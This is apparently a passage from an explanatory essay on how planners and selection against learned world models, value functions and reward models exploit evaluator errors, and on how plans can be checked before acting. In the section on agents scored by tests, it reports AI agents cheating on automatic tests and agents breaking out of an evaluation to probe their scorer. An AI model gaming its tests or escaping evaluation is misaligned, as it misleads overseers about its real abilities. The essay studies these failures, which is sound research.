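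In some early experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber saw their agent find errors in the model. In some games it moved in a way that kept the monsters from firing, and it could make a fireball disappear as it formed. The controller had access to the network's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find, while more randomness made them harder to find. An agent trained against the imperfect model at a temperature of 1.15 averaged 1,092 in the real game, compared with 820 for the best entry on the public leaderboard, although its results varied a lot.

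The game-playing program MuZero learns its model from its own games, so the model is trained mostly on the kinds of moves that the program already favours. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how this affects the model's predictions about other moves. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft, and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. In states that the agents visited, the researchers compared the model's predicted reward with the actual reward for every possible sequence of four actions (eight for the cart). The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be.

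MuZero normally limits the damage with a *policy prior*, a network that suggests promising moves for the search to follow. When He and colleagues replaced this prior with one that treated all moves alike, search with the learned model failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. It worked to some extent for the cart, but much less well than the same search using the game's real rules. When they restored the policy prior, planning with the learned model improved modestly on the prior's own suggestions in two of the three games.

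He et al. conclude that the prior saves time and also keeps the search in areas where the model is accurate. They found that the model was inaccurate on unfamiliar plans, and that search without the prior moved towards those plans. They measured the size of the errors but not their direction, so their results don't show that the search favoured overrated plans in particular.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) does show this. The researchers tested published world models that predict compressed descriptions of camera images. The planner receives a picture of the goal and looks for actions whose predicted result is closest to it. It starts with 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted results are closest to the goal, draws 300 new sequences that resemble those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. Benchmarks usually test only the finished behaviour, but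 Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan after every round.

In one task, the agent has to get through a door to the other side of a wall. The plan succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that the plan from an earlier round had solved. In all 61 problems where Tian and colleagues could compare the two plans, the failed plan had the better score.

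Tian and colleagues traced most of this to a fault in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for every unit of action, but the recorded positions show it moving only one. The model learned both, and its predictions of the agent's position were off by half. The search then found plans with oversized actions that exploited the mismatch. When they trained the model further on corrected positions, the success rate after 30 rounds rose to 82%, and the share of solved problems that the planner later lost fell to 5%.

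When two candidates differed in predicted cost, 85% of the difference was real after 10 rounds of search, but only 44% was after 20, because the search had by then collected many candidates whose predicted costs were too low. This is the selection effect from the previous section, measured in a working planner.

The door task was one of the worst cases. Tian and colleagues tried thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%. Replanning during a task also hides much of the damage. The standard procedure for the door task stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent replan from wherever it ends up. With two plans, the agent succeeded 88% of the time.

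*When More Planning Hurts* (2026) describes the same pattern in a single scene. With four rounds of improvement, the planner chose a plan that had a predicted cost of 19.7 and succeeded. With eight or twelve rounds, it chose one that had a predicted cost of 10.3 and failed. With another version of the model, the predicted cost fell from 21.7 to 7.5, and the task again went from success to failure. One scene can't show how common this is. The paper also lists several possible causes besides errors in the world model, such as a poor measure of distance to the goal.

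*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains why such errors exist. World models usually learn from recordings of experts, but a planner chooses actions solely to lower the predicted cost, even if no expert would take them. It can therefore push the model into states that were rare in training.

In other experiments, the predicted and achieved results differ with no sign that the search caused the difference. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that search by random sampling with planners that calculate how to improve a plan. When planning 10 steps ahead, all of them overestimated their reward by between 2.05 and 2.19. If the stronger optimisers had been exploiting the model, their gap should have been clearly larger. The value function's training method deliberately favours better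 outcomes, which explains an overestimate of this kind. Another planner, *Dream-MPC* (2026), showed only a small gap in a task where the agent swings a jointed arm upright, probably because it planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

Ordinary errors can ruin a plan if they affect something important. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) tested world models of 26 Atari games on recorded actions, so no planner could steer towards the errors. The errors in predicted reward were concentrated at moments when the game gives a reward or ends, and the predicted images often looked fine.

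Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, added random noise to the predictions of a perfect model. The agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid. It succeeded 97% of the time when the noise affected only irrelevant details, such as the movements of a distracting object. It succeeded 37% of the time when most of the noise was in the positions of the agent and the key and in the state of the door, although the total prediction error differed by only 1%. Random noise has no pattern that a planner could learn to exploit. The optimizer's curse probably had some effect, since the agent chose the best of 256 noisy predictions at each step, but the experiment mainly shows the effect of model errors in details that matter to the task.

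A planner can also gain from searching even when its expectations are very wrong. In *pico-WAM*, Pandya (2026) trained a small network on 206 demonstrations of Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The network could either imitate the demonstrations or score 256 possible plans and carry out the first action of the highest-scoring one. When it had learned only from demonstrations, imitation covered 72.1% of the target on average and searching covered 43.8%. Pandya then also trained the network on the simulated results of thousands of altered action sequences that no demonstrator had chosen. With this training, searching covered 78.4% and imitation covered 71.4%.

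Even with the extra training, the network predicted that the chosen plans would move the block 10.9 pixels closer to the target, but they moved it 1.2 pixels closer on average. The search still helped because the network had become better at ranking plans. Some harmful errors remained, since scoring the plans with the real simulator increased coverage by another 12.2 percentage points. A separate network trained only to imitate also reached 78.3% coverage, but it completed the task in 23.3% of attempts, compared with 32.8% for the searching agent.

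*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) found a larger benefit in the same task. A single plan from a small search succeeded 12.5% of the time, and this rose to 67.4% when the planner scored 9,000 action sequences with the same model and scoring method. The planner in the door task also scored 9,000 sequences, in 30 rounds of 300, but the last 19 rounds made the plans worse. How much search is too much therefore depends on the particular model's errors. Predicted costs fall in both tasks, so nobody could have used them to tell the two tasks apart.

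### Search with a learned value function

A planner that looks only a few moves ahead also relies on a value function to judge the states it reaches. Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) examined such a planner in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, using a game they built with the StarCraft II engine. Two players buy buildings that send troops along two lanes, and a player who destroys one of the opponent's bases wins. The agent uses a learned model to predict the results of its next two decisions and a learned value function to estimate its chance of winning from there. It then works backwards from those estimates using minimax.

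Five developers of the system spent about four hours looking through the agent's searches in games it had lost. In one search, the model predicted that one of the agent's bases would have almost no health left, which should have ended the game. The search didn't treat this as a loss and continued to a state on the next turn that could never occur. The value function gave that state some chance of winning, and minimax passed the value back to the start of the search. As a result, the search ranked a losing line of play above one that was probably better.

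The developers also noticed that the model sometimes predicted a damaged base would recover, which the game's rules don't allow. They wrote a program to look for these predictions and found them in four of six lost games, at the decision just before the agent lost.

Lam and colleagues think the agent needed more training on situations in which its own bases were close to destruction, which it had rarely seen because it usually won. The underlying fault was therefore inexperience, but the search made it worse by choosing a loss that the value function didn't detect over one that it did. They looked only at defeats and didn't vary the search depth, so we can't tell how often searching led to a worse decision than not searching. The agent played well overall, probably better than most people with some experience of the game.

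A program's own search may seldom lead to the positions that its value function misjudges, but an opponent can look for them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. Their programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though they were not good at Go in general. The most effective strategy gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then gradually surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. It also worked against other superhuman programs.

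Here the attacking programs found the errors, and KataGo's search failed to correct them. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, where someone with a different aim exploits the measure. The attacks don't show that KataGo steers itself into positions it overrates. The same search and value function still play at a superhuman level against opponents who aren't looking for such positions.

Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. They trained KataGo on positions that people had constructed to show the weakness, trained it repeatedly against new attacking programs, and replaced its network with one of a different design. Some of these changes stopped the known attacks, but none held up against newly trained attackers, and most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again variations on the ring. KataGo seems to have learned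 to handle the examples without learning the general rule behind them, which suggests that a lack of examples was not the whole problem.

### Selection against learned reward models

A *reward model* is a learned judge of a language model's answers, usually trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The simplest way to use one is *best-of-n* selection, where a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. We can search more intensively by increasing n.

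To see what harder selection does to the true quality, researchers would need people to judge an enormous number of answers. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a large reward model in place of the people. They took its judgements as the truth, trained smaller reward models on them, and then optimised answers against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the true reward rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, the true reward followed the curve

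R = d · (α − β · d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the language model's usual ones. The constant α describes how much selection helps at first, and β how quickly the errors take over. The curve has its peak at d = α/(2β).

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is about ln n − (n − 1)/n. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 16 already gives 0.99, and picking the best of 60,000 still gives 1.16. The true reward declines slowly after the peak because d grows slowly with n. Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall when they trained the language model itself against the reward model, with ln d in place of the second d in the formula.

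This experiment varied the amount of optimisation and kept the evaluator fixed, so it is good evidence that optimisation finds the evaluator's errors, and equally good evidence that a moderate amount of optimisation helps. But another reward model replaced the people, so the results don't include the mistakes people make when they compare answers.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Audrey Huang and colleagues later proved that best-of-n can do as well as any method under demanding conditions if n is chosen well, but that it exploits the evaluator's errors when n is large. They proposed a more pessimistic selection rule to prevent this.

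In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) looked for the same effect in simulated robots. Their planner starts from a *cloned policy*, a network that imitates recorded behaviour. At each step, it generates 256 plans by adding noise to what the cloned policy would do over the next 20 steps, and scores them with a reward model trained on comparisons. It then averages the plans, giving higher-scored ones more weight, and carries out the first action of the average. In a gentle search the weights are nearly equal, while in a hard search almost all the weight goes to the top-scored plan. The planner could simulate the results of every plan exactly, so any scoring error came from the reward model.

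| Task, and what the reward model learned from | Cloned policy, no search | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 simulated comparisons | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human comparisons | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 simulated comparisons | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

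The numbers are average true returns. The last column shows that hard search works very well when the scores are right. With learned scores, it did worse than no search in every row. In a fourth task, where the robot hops on one leg, hard search did worse than gentle search even with the true reward, because the planner couldn't search far enough ahead to keep the robot from falling over. The reward model therefore did not cause all of the loss in that task.

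The reward model that learned from human comparisons of the drawer task looked the best in testing, where it predicted 97% of the comparisons that Bakshi and Bose had set aside. Yet with hard search, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, while the cloned policy opened it in 10 out of 10. In the runs they recorded, the robot's hand pulled at the air about 10 cm in front of the handle.

The model that learned from 500 simulated comparisons got 88% of its test comparisons right, but its scores for the planner's own candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. The test comparisons were between recorded clips that often differed a lot, whereas the planner had to choose between 256 variations of one plan. This result illustrates why a low average error on a sample is weak evidence that an evaluator will be accurate on the plans an agent will choose between. Another type of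 reward model, which judged camera images, got about 87% of its test comparisons right, but the drawer opened in only 1 run out of 10 when the planner searched hard against it.

Bakshi and Bose distinguish two ways the search went wrong. In the drawer task with simulated comparisons, searching harder raised the reward model's estimate of the robot's actual behaviour while the true return fell. The robot had moved its hand to a part of the workspace that was absent from the training data, and the reward model overrated it, which is an example of extremal Goodhart. With the human comparisons, and in the plate task, even the reward model's estimate of the robot's behaviour fell. The plans looked good when the planner chose them but not after it had replanned a few times. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the optimizer's curse recurring over successive decisions, though they say they have not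 proven the mechanism.

In each task, the results lay close to a curve of the same form as the one Gao and colleagues found. In the running task, the true return rose and then fell as the planner searched harder. In the drawer and plate tasks, even the gentlest search lowered it, because the reward model was so poor at ranking the planner's candidates. In another task, where the robot opens a window, hard search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, regardless of how many comparisons the reward model had learned from.

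More data can make harder search help rather than hurt, but not reliably. With 2,000 simulated comparisons instead of 500, harder search raised the return in the drawer task from 899 to 948, but still cut it in the plate task from 977 to 319.

Bakshi and Bose also tried plain best-of-n selection, choosing among noisy copies of a single action instead of written answers. In the drawer task, taking one noisy action at each step gave a return of 755, while choosing the best of 16 with a reward model trained on 500 comparisons gave 530. In the plate task, the return fell from 878 to 375. With 2,000 comparisons, selection helped in both tasks for every n they tried.

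All the experiments used simulations and small networks, mostly with 10 runs per result, and the two researchers provided the human comparisons themselves. The exact numbers may not carry over to larger systems. But the experiments cover several tasks and, unlike most studies, include a comparison with a perfect evaluator. They strongly suggest that the scores caused the failures in the drawer and plate tasks.

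### AI agents scored by tests

An automatic test often determines whether an AI agent has succeeded at writing software or carrying out a research task. The test is the evaluator, and the agent can sometimes pass it without doing the work, for example by exploiting a bug in the scoring program.

METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, summarises its results as a *time horizon*. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In June 2026, METR published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust.

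Such a large difference is possible because the time horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model solves 35% of 100-hour tasks honestly and passes another 25% by cheating. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, which puts its time horizon above 100 hours, but 35% if cheating counts as failure, which puts the horizon below 100 hours. When honest success declines slowly as tasks get longer, a moderate amount of cheating can move the crossing point far.

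A value function can be wrong about a state that the agent reached by accident, but a flaw in a test raises the score only if the agent does something that takes advantage of it. The cheating runs are therefore cases of an agent finding errors in its evaluator. We can't tell from these runs whether the model worked out what the test would reward or repeated a habit that had earned high scores in training. In August 2026, METR reported that another group of agents, which had broken out of an OpenAI evaluation, seemed to be mainly trying to understand how its scorer worked.

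The lower estimate of 11.3 hours still describes a capable agent, since that is more than a full day's work for a skilled person. But anyone who took the test results at face value would have concluded that the model could handle tasks more than twenty times as long.

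## Can a plan be checked without carrying it out?

The faults in most of the last section's overrated plans showed only when somebody carried the plans out. That does no harm in a computer game, but a robot that learns about rotten timbers this way loses its parcel, so its owner would rather find the fault before the robot acts.

We can check a plan on paper for two kinds of fault. *Verification* means checking whether the plan does what it should according to a given model, while *validation* means checking whether the model and the goal fit the real world and what people want. Some people use these words differently. For example, the best-known "plan validator" does what we call verification.

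### Stepping through a plan

That program is VAL, which was first used to check plans in an international planning competition. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes how the organisers used it to check several thousand plans.

For a simple STRIPS plan, VAL starts with a list of the facts that hold initially and checks whether it contains the preconditions of the first action. If one is missing, the plan is invalid. Otherwise VAL deletes the facts that the action makes false, adds the ones it makes true, and moves on to the next action. After the last action, it compares the list with the goal.

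Suppose the delivery robot plans to drive to the bridge, cross it and hand over the parcel. Crossing requires "robot at bridge" and "bridge standing". The drive makes the first fact true, and the second was true from the start, so the crossing passes the check. If the plan left out the drive, VAL would stop at the crossing and suggest a repair.

Checking a 30-step plan takes 30 rounds of this, even if the planner had to find it among 10^30 others. The check is slow only if the plan is very long, as in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where moving a tower of 64 discs takes at least 2^64 − 1 moves. A single pass also shows only that the plan works. Confirming that no better plan exists would require another search, to rule out all the others.

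Some conditions have to hold throughout an action, such as keeping a battery above its minimum charge. Howey and colleagues extended VAL to handle quantities that change continuously. Such a quantity can break a condition partway through an action even if the condition holds at the start and end. In one of their examples, t⁴ − 3t + 1 has to stay above 0 while t goes from 0 to 3. It is 1 when t is 0 and 73 when t is 3, but −1 when t is 1. VAL has to find where such an expression crosses zero, so it accepts only certain kinds of function.

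A checker can also contain mistakes. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) found that the plan checker VAL accepted some plans that don't work. In one case, an action needed a fact about two objects called OA and OB, but VAL accepted the same fact about O and AOB because both pairs of names spell OAOB when run together. The standard competition problems had never exposed this bug.

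Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote a new checker and proved that it accepts exactly the valid plans. They used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The proof depends on their definition of a valid plan, which people have to read and agree with, and it doesn't cover the part of the checker that reads the input files.

### When actions can fail

Checking a plan gets harder when its actions have uncertain results. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk) uses the example of building a sandcastle. Digging a moat works half the time. Building the castle works half the time if there is a moat, and a quarter of the time if there isn't. The plan "dig, then build" succeeds with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × ¼ = 3/8. Digging twice before building raises this to 7/16.

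We got these numbers by following each plan through every way it could go. Every uncertain step can double the number of cases, so a 30-step plan can have a billion. Littman and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fixed plan succeeds with more than a given probability is PP-complete when each state is described as a list of yes-or-no facts. PP is roughly the class of questions about whether most of a huge number of cases turn out a certain way, and nobody knows a fast method that always answers them. Finding a plan seems harder still, because the planner has to come up with one and then answer such a question about it.

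In practice, we can simulate the plan many times and count the successes. Each run takes little compute, and after 10,000 runs the share of successes is usually within one percentage point of the model's probability of success. However, if the plan ends in disaster once in a million runs, there is a 99% chance that the disaster won't occur in any of the 10,000 simulations.

### A plan that passes every check

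The shortcut over the old bridge passes all of these checks. VAL accepts the plan if the model lists "bridge standing" as a fact, and an exact calculation confirms the score of 7.4 if the model gives the bridge a 0.98 chance of holding. The checks only compare the plan with the model, so the plan can pass even if the timbers are rotten. Repeating the calculation or checking it with a theorem prover would not reveal the rot.

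Babuška and Oden (2006) similarly argue in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* that, for computer models of physical events, verification can give a high degree of confidence and validation is the major bottleneck.

The goal needs validation too. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* notes that a quality such as a teacher's effectiveness can't be measured directly, so people infer it from student ratings or other observable data, and Goodhart's law can then apply. Likewise, a proof that the robot's plan maximises its utility function would not take the villagers into account, because they are not part of that function. Howey and colleagues add that some goals are too political, ambiguous or secret to express in any planning language, in which case a program can check only that the plan is executable.

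### Can anyone prove a model right?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that nobody can verify the models that governments use for decisions such as where to bury nuclear waste. By "verifying" a model they mean showing that it is true, which we call validation.

"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" gives the example of someone who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but she goes out because her mother has died. Her statement was incomplete rather than false, since it left out everything that might interfere. Only a *closed* system, such as a proof in mathematics, leaves nothing out. Models of nature are open. A groundwater model, for example, depends on how easily water flows through the rock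 at every point, but geologists can measure this in only a few places. If they drilled everywhere, the holes might change the flow.

A model that predicts a result correctly may still be wrong, because other models may imply the same result. Errors can also cancel out. Suppose a robot believes that it drives at 12 km/h and that the road is 24 km long, when the real figures are 10 km/h and 20 km. It correctly predicts a two-hour trip every time. On a 30 km route whose length it knows, it predicts two and a half hours, but the trip takes three.

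Modellers usually adjust a model until it fits past observations, and they often keep adjusting it when they test it on more data. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with what happened later. None of the models had made accurate predictions.

They conclude that observations can only *confirm* a model, by making it more probable, and that numerous and varied observations confirm it more strongly. But Rykiel (1996), writing about ecology, found that some authors consider validation essential, some consider it impossible, and others think a model can only be shown to be wrong.

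Oreskes and colleagues remark in passing that the same is no doubt true of many AI models. Some agents, though, work in closed systems. A chess program can't be wrong about how a bishop moves, because the rules in its model are the rules of the game, although its estimate of who is winning may still be wrong. I think the argument does apply to a robot that acts outdoors, but it matters less there in some ways and more in another. The delivery robot doesn't need a true model, since its estimate of 0.98 leads to the right choice as long as the true value is above about 0.933. It can also correct its model after a bad trip, whereas nobody can wait thousands of years to see whether a waste site leaks.

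But unlike a groundwater model, a planner searches for the plan that does best by its own predictions, so a good record on ordinary trips is weaker evidence that it is right about the plan it picks.

### Proofs of safety

Some researchers nevertheless want to base AI safety on verification. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed an approach called *guaranteed safe AI*. It requires a formal model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that, according to the model, the AI system's actions meet the specification. People would not have to trust the system that finds the plan, because a much simpler program could check the proof.

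Critics mostly accept that such proofs would be worth having but doubt that anyone can supply the premises. A proof about a model holds for the world only if the model fits the world, and the argument of Oreskes and colleagues applies to that condition. Nobody has a formal model of a human body or a city that predicts everything a plan might do to it. A formal definition of harm may be just as hard to write.

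Supporters reply that the model can allow for a range of possibilities instead of making one exact prediction, as long as the proof holds for all of them. Suppose engineers are sure that the bridge holds with a probability between 0.95 and 0.99. The shortcut is then worth at least 30 × 0.95 − 22 = 6.5, which is provably better than the road's 6. If the true probability is 0.8, the proof is still correct but doesn't apply. The engineers could widen the range to include 0.8, but the shortcut might then be worth only 2.0, so the robot can't prove that the shortcut is better and, if cautious, takes the road.

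A wider range makes the premises easier to believe but lets the robot do less. This seems a reasonable tradeoff for machines in controlled settings, where engineers can inspect the parts. The tradeoff looks much harder for plans whose effects depend on how people react.

### Language models that check their own plans

When nobody can write a formal model, a judge can read the plan and give an opinion. Many developers use a language model as the judge, often the same one that wrote the plan.

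*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested the idea with OpenAI's GPT-4 on problems that have an exact checker. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, linked points must have different colours. Blocksworld is a puzzle about rearranging towers of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with its actions renamed to words such as "succumb" and its conditions to words such as "pain".

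Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 propose an answer and then check it in a separate query. If GPT-4 found a fault, they fed its criticism into the next attempt, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 the same question up to 15 times with no feedback and let an exact checker (VAL, for the block puzzles) pick out any correct answer.

| Problem | Solved in one attempt | Solved with GPT-4 as checker | Solved with exact checker | Correct answers GPT-4 rejected | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted |
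|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 28% | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 40% | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 68% | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 9% | 97.1% | 0.5% |

Self-checking helped only in ordinary Blocksworld. In graph colouring, GPT-4 correctly judged 72.4% of 500 answers, but rejecting all of them would have been right 76.4% of the time. In the Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it as wrong.

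The two block puzzles have the same logical structure, so VAL treats them alike. GPT-4 rejected about one in six correct plans when the words were familiar, and nearly all correct plans when the words were unfamiliar. This suggests that it relied heavily on how plans usually look and much less on tracking the facts from step to step.

Stechly and colleagues also varied how much detail GPT-4 got from the exact checker about its mistakes. They report that this made little difference and conclude that most of the benefit came from making many guesses and checking them reliably. Their results for ordinary Blocksworld don't fit that conclusion very well. GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems when the feedback was only that a plan was wrong, and 87% when the feedback included the first step that failed.

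GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models are better at checking. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three more recent models solve difficult mathematics problems and then judge each step of their own solutions. Human experts had marked the same steps. On all but a few problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had got right when solving the problem. A model that approved everything would have scored the same on both, so these models were detecting some of their own mistakes. But unlike a mathematical step, a plan for crossing a bridge can be right or wrong depending on the state of the world.

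### Separating a bad plan from bad execution

When an AI agent fails, it may have planned badly or failed to carry out a good plan. An agent can also follow a bad plan perfectly, or reach the goal by ignoring its plan. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging the plan and its execution separately, using different language-model judges. GPA stands for Goal-Plan-Action. The Plan Quality judge checks whether the plan breaks the goal into suitable steps, and the Plan Adherence judge checks whether the agent did what it had planned.

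The researchers tested the judges on records of agents that had searched the web and used other tools to answer hard questions. People had marked 281 errors in the 59 records used for the final test. Together, the judges found 95% of these errors, while a single judge with one general prompt found about 55%.

The Plan Quality judge was among the weakest. It found 10 of the 14 plan-quality errors that people had marked, but only 37% of its reports matched one of those errors. Jia and colleagues say the true figure is probably higher, because their judges also found real errors that people had missed. With so few cases, the numbers are rough. The judge's scores were also less consistent than the other judges' when it scored the same record several times, although a more detailed scoring guide improved this considerably.

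The method separates the plan from its execution, but it doesn't predict whether a plan will work, because the judges read records of finished runs. Those records can show that a website was down or that a search found nothing. A judge given only the plan has a harder task because it lacks this information.

### Research ideas before and after

A research proposal is a plan that experts routinely judge before anyone carries it out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how reliable these judgements are. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas for language-processing research without knowing who wrote them, and had given higher ratings to those from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet than to those from human researchers.

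For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI system. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about it. They could change details of the experiments but not the main method. Then 58 experts reviewed the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average rating out of 10 | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
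|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas' ratings fell significantly more than the human ideas' ratings on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower ratings, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. For most measures, an idea's rating beforehand barely predicted its rating afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterwards.

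Reviewers had to guess whether a method would be effective before the work was done, but could read the results afterwards. They also held finished experiments to a higher standard of rigour. That may explain why the overall rating of human ideas fell too, but it doesn't explain why the rating of AI ideas fell so much further.

Part of the explanation may be the optimizer's curse. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system started from 4,000 rough ideas per topic and ranked them in a tournament. If the ranking favored the same surface qualities that impress human reviewers, the winners would tend to look better than they were. Si and colleagues didn't test this. The later ratings are also opinions, not true values, and the AI system is now old. Still, the experiment is good evidence that expert readers can prefer one group of plans before they are carried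 out and lose that preference after seeing the results.

### Is checking easier than generating?

People who rely on judges often assume that checking a plan is easier than coming up with one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the usual reason: generating an answer means searching a huge space of possibilities, whereas checking means looking at one. Anyone with a reliable checker can also generate answers by proposing candidates and testing each, so the difference between the two tasks is the work of searching. The P versus NP question is whether a clever method can always avoid that search for problems whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no.

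According to *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026), someone who constructs a chain of deductions has to find a path to the conclusion, while a checker only has to test each link. Neural networks can learn to check solutions without learning to construct them. For *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), researchers trained a small language model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. It learned to tell correct routes from incorrect ones but not to produce them.

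Checking an answer may not be easier than producing one when there are many correct answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of naming two networks that differ in structure, which is easy because we can give one an extra link. But if we are given two large networks with the same number of points and links, it may be hard to tell whether they are the same network drawn differently. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every pair. Similarly, an agent may easily write a plan that happens to be safe, but a judge that must assess any plan it receives will face some very difficult cases.

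Checking also gives little advantage when the checker lacks the knowledge the answer depends on. *The Future of Facts* (2026) tested language models on invented facts and found that they could verify a fact better than they could state it only if their exposure to it in training fell within a certain range. Someone who doesn't know about the timbers can't spot the mistake in the robot's plan, however carefully they read it.

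An unreliable checker is a poor filter when good plans are rare. *Rubric Curriculum RL* points out that selecting with an approximate judge raises the expected quality without guaranteeing a correct result. Suppose one plan in 100 works, and the judge makes mistakes at the rates GPT-4 did in ordinary Blocksworld, accepting about 85% of the working plans and 19% of the others. About 4.4% of the accepted plans work. That is over four times the rate from picking at random, but more than 95% of the accepted plans still fail. This assumes that the faulty plans are no more likely to be accepted than the ones GPT-4 judged. If the planner had designed its plans to pass the check, the share that work would be even lower.

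## What can trials in the real environment establish?

A trial can reveal faults that no check on paper would find, such as rotten timbers. But a trial also takes time and may do damage, so the agent has to decide whether it is worth running.

Suppose the delivery robot can inspect the bridge before it crosses. The inspection takes an hour and shows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If it will, the robot delivers after 3 hours and gets 10 − 3 = 7. If it won't, the robot spends another hour getting back to the road, delivers after 6 hours and gets 4. When the bridge holds with probability q, inspecting is worth

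7q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 3q.

| What the robot does | Worth if q = 0.8 (the truth) | Worth if q = 0.98 (the robot's belief) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the road | 6 | 6 |
| Crosses without inspecting | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| Inspects first | 6.4 | 6.94 |

Inspecting is actually the best option, worth 4.4 more than crossing blindly. But the robot relies on its belief of 0.98, which makes the inspection look like a waste of an hour. So it drives straight onto the bridge and skips the test that would have corrected its belief.

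Inspecting is the best choice when q is between 2/3 and about 0.963, but the robot has to judge whether q is in that range using its own estimate, which comes from the heuristic that the inspection would test. If the robot is too pessimistic and puts q at 0.5, it takes the road every time and never learns that the bridge is better than it thought.

A little doubt about the estimate can change the decision. Suppose the robot assigns a 10% chance to its inspection report being out of date, in which case the bridge holds with probability 0.5. Its overall estimate that the bridge will hold then falls from 0.98 to 0.932. Crossing is now worth 5.96 and inspecting 6.80, so it inspects. But the robot needs a reason to have that doubt, and an overconfident heuristic won't provide one. The robot's owner could instead make it inspect every bridge before its first crossing, whatever its estimate. This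 lowers expected utility by 0.46 per bridge if the figure of 0.98 is right, and raises it by 4.4 if the true figure is 0.8.

### Failures too rare to see

Trying the plan is less informative than this inspection. A bridge with q = 0.8 holds four times out of five, so one successful crossing is weak evidence of its reliability, and the robot's owner needs many successful crossings.

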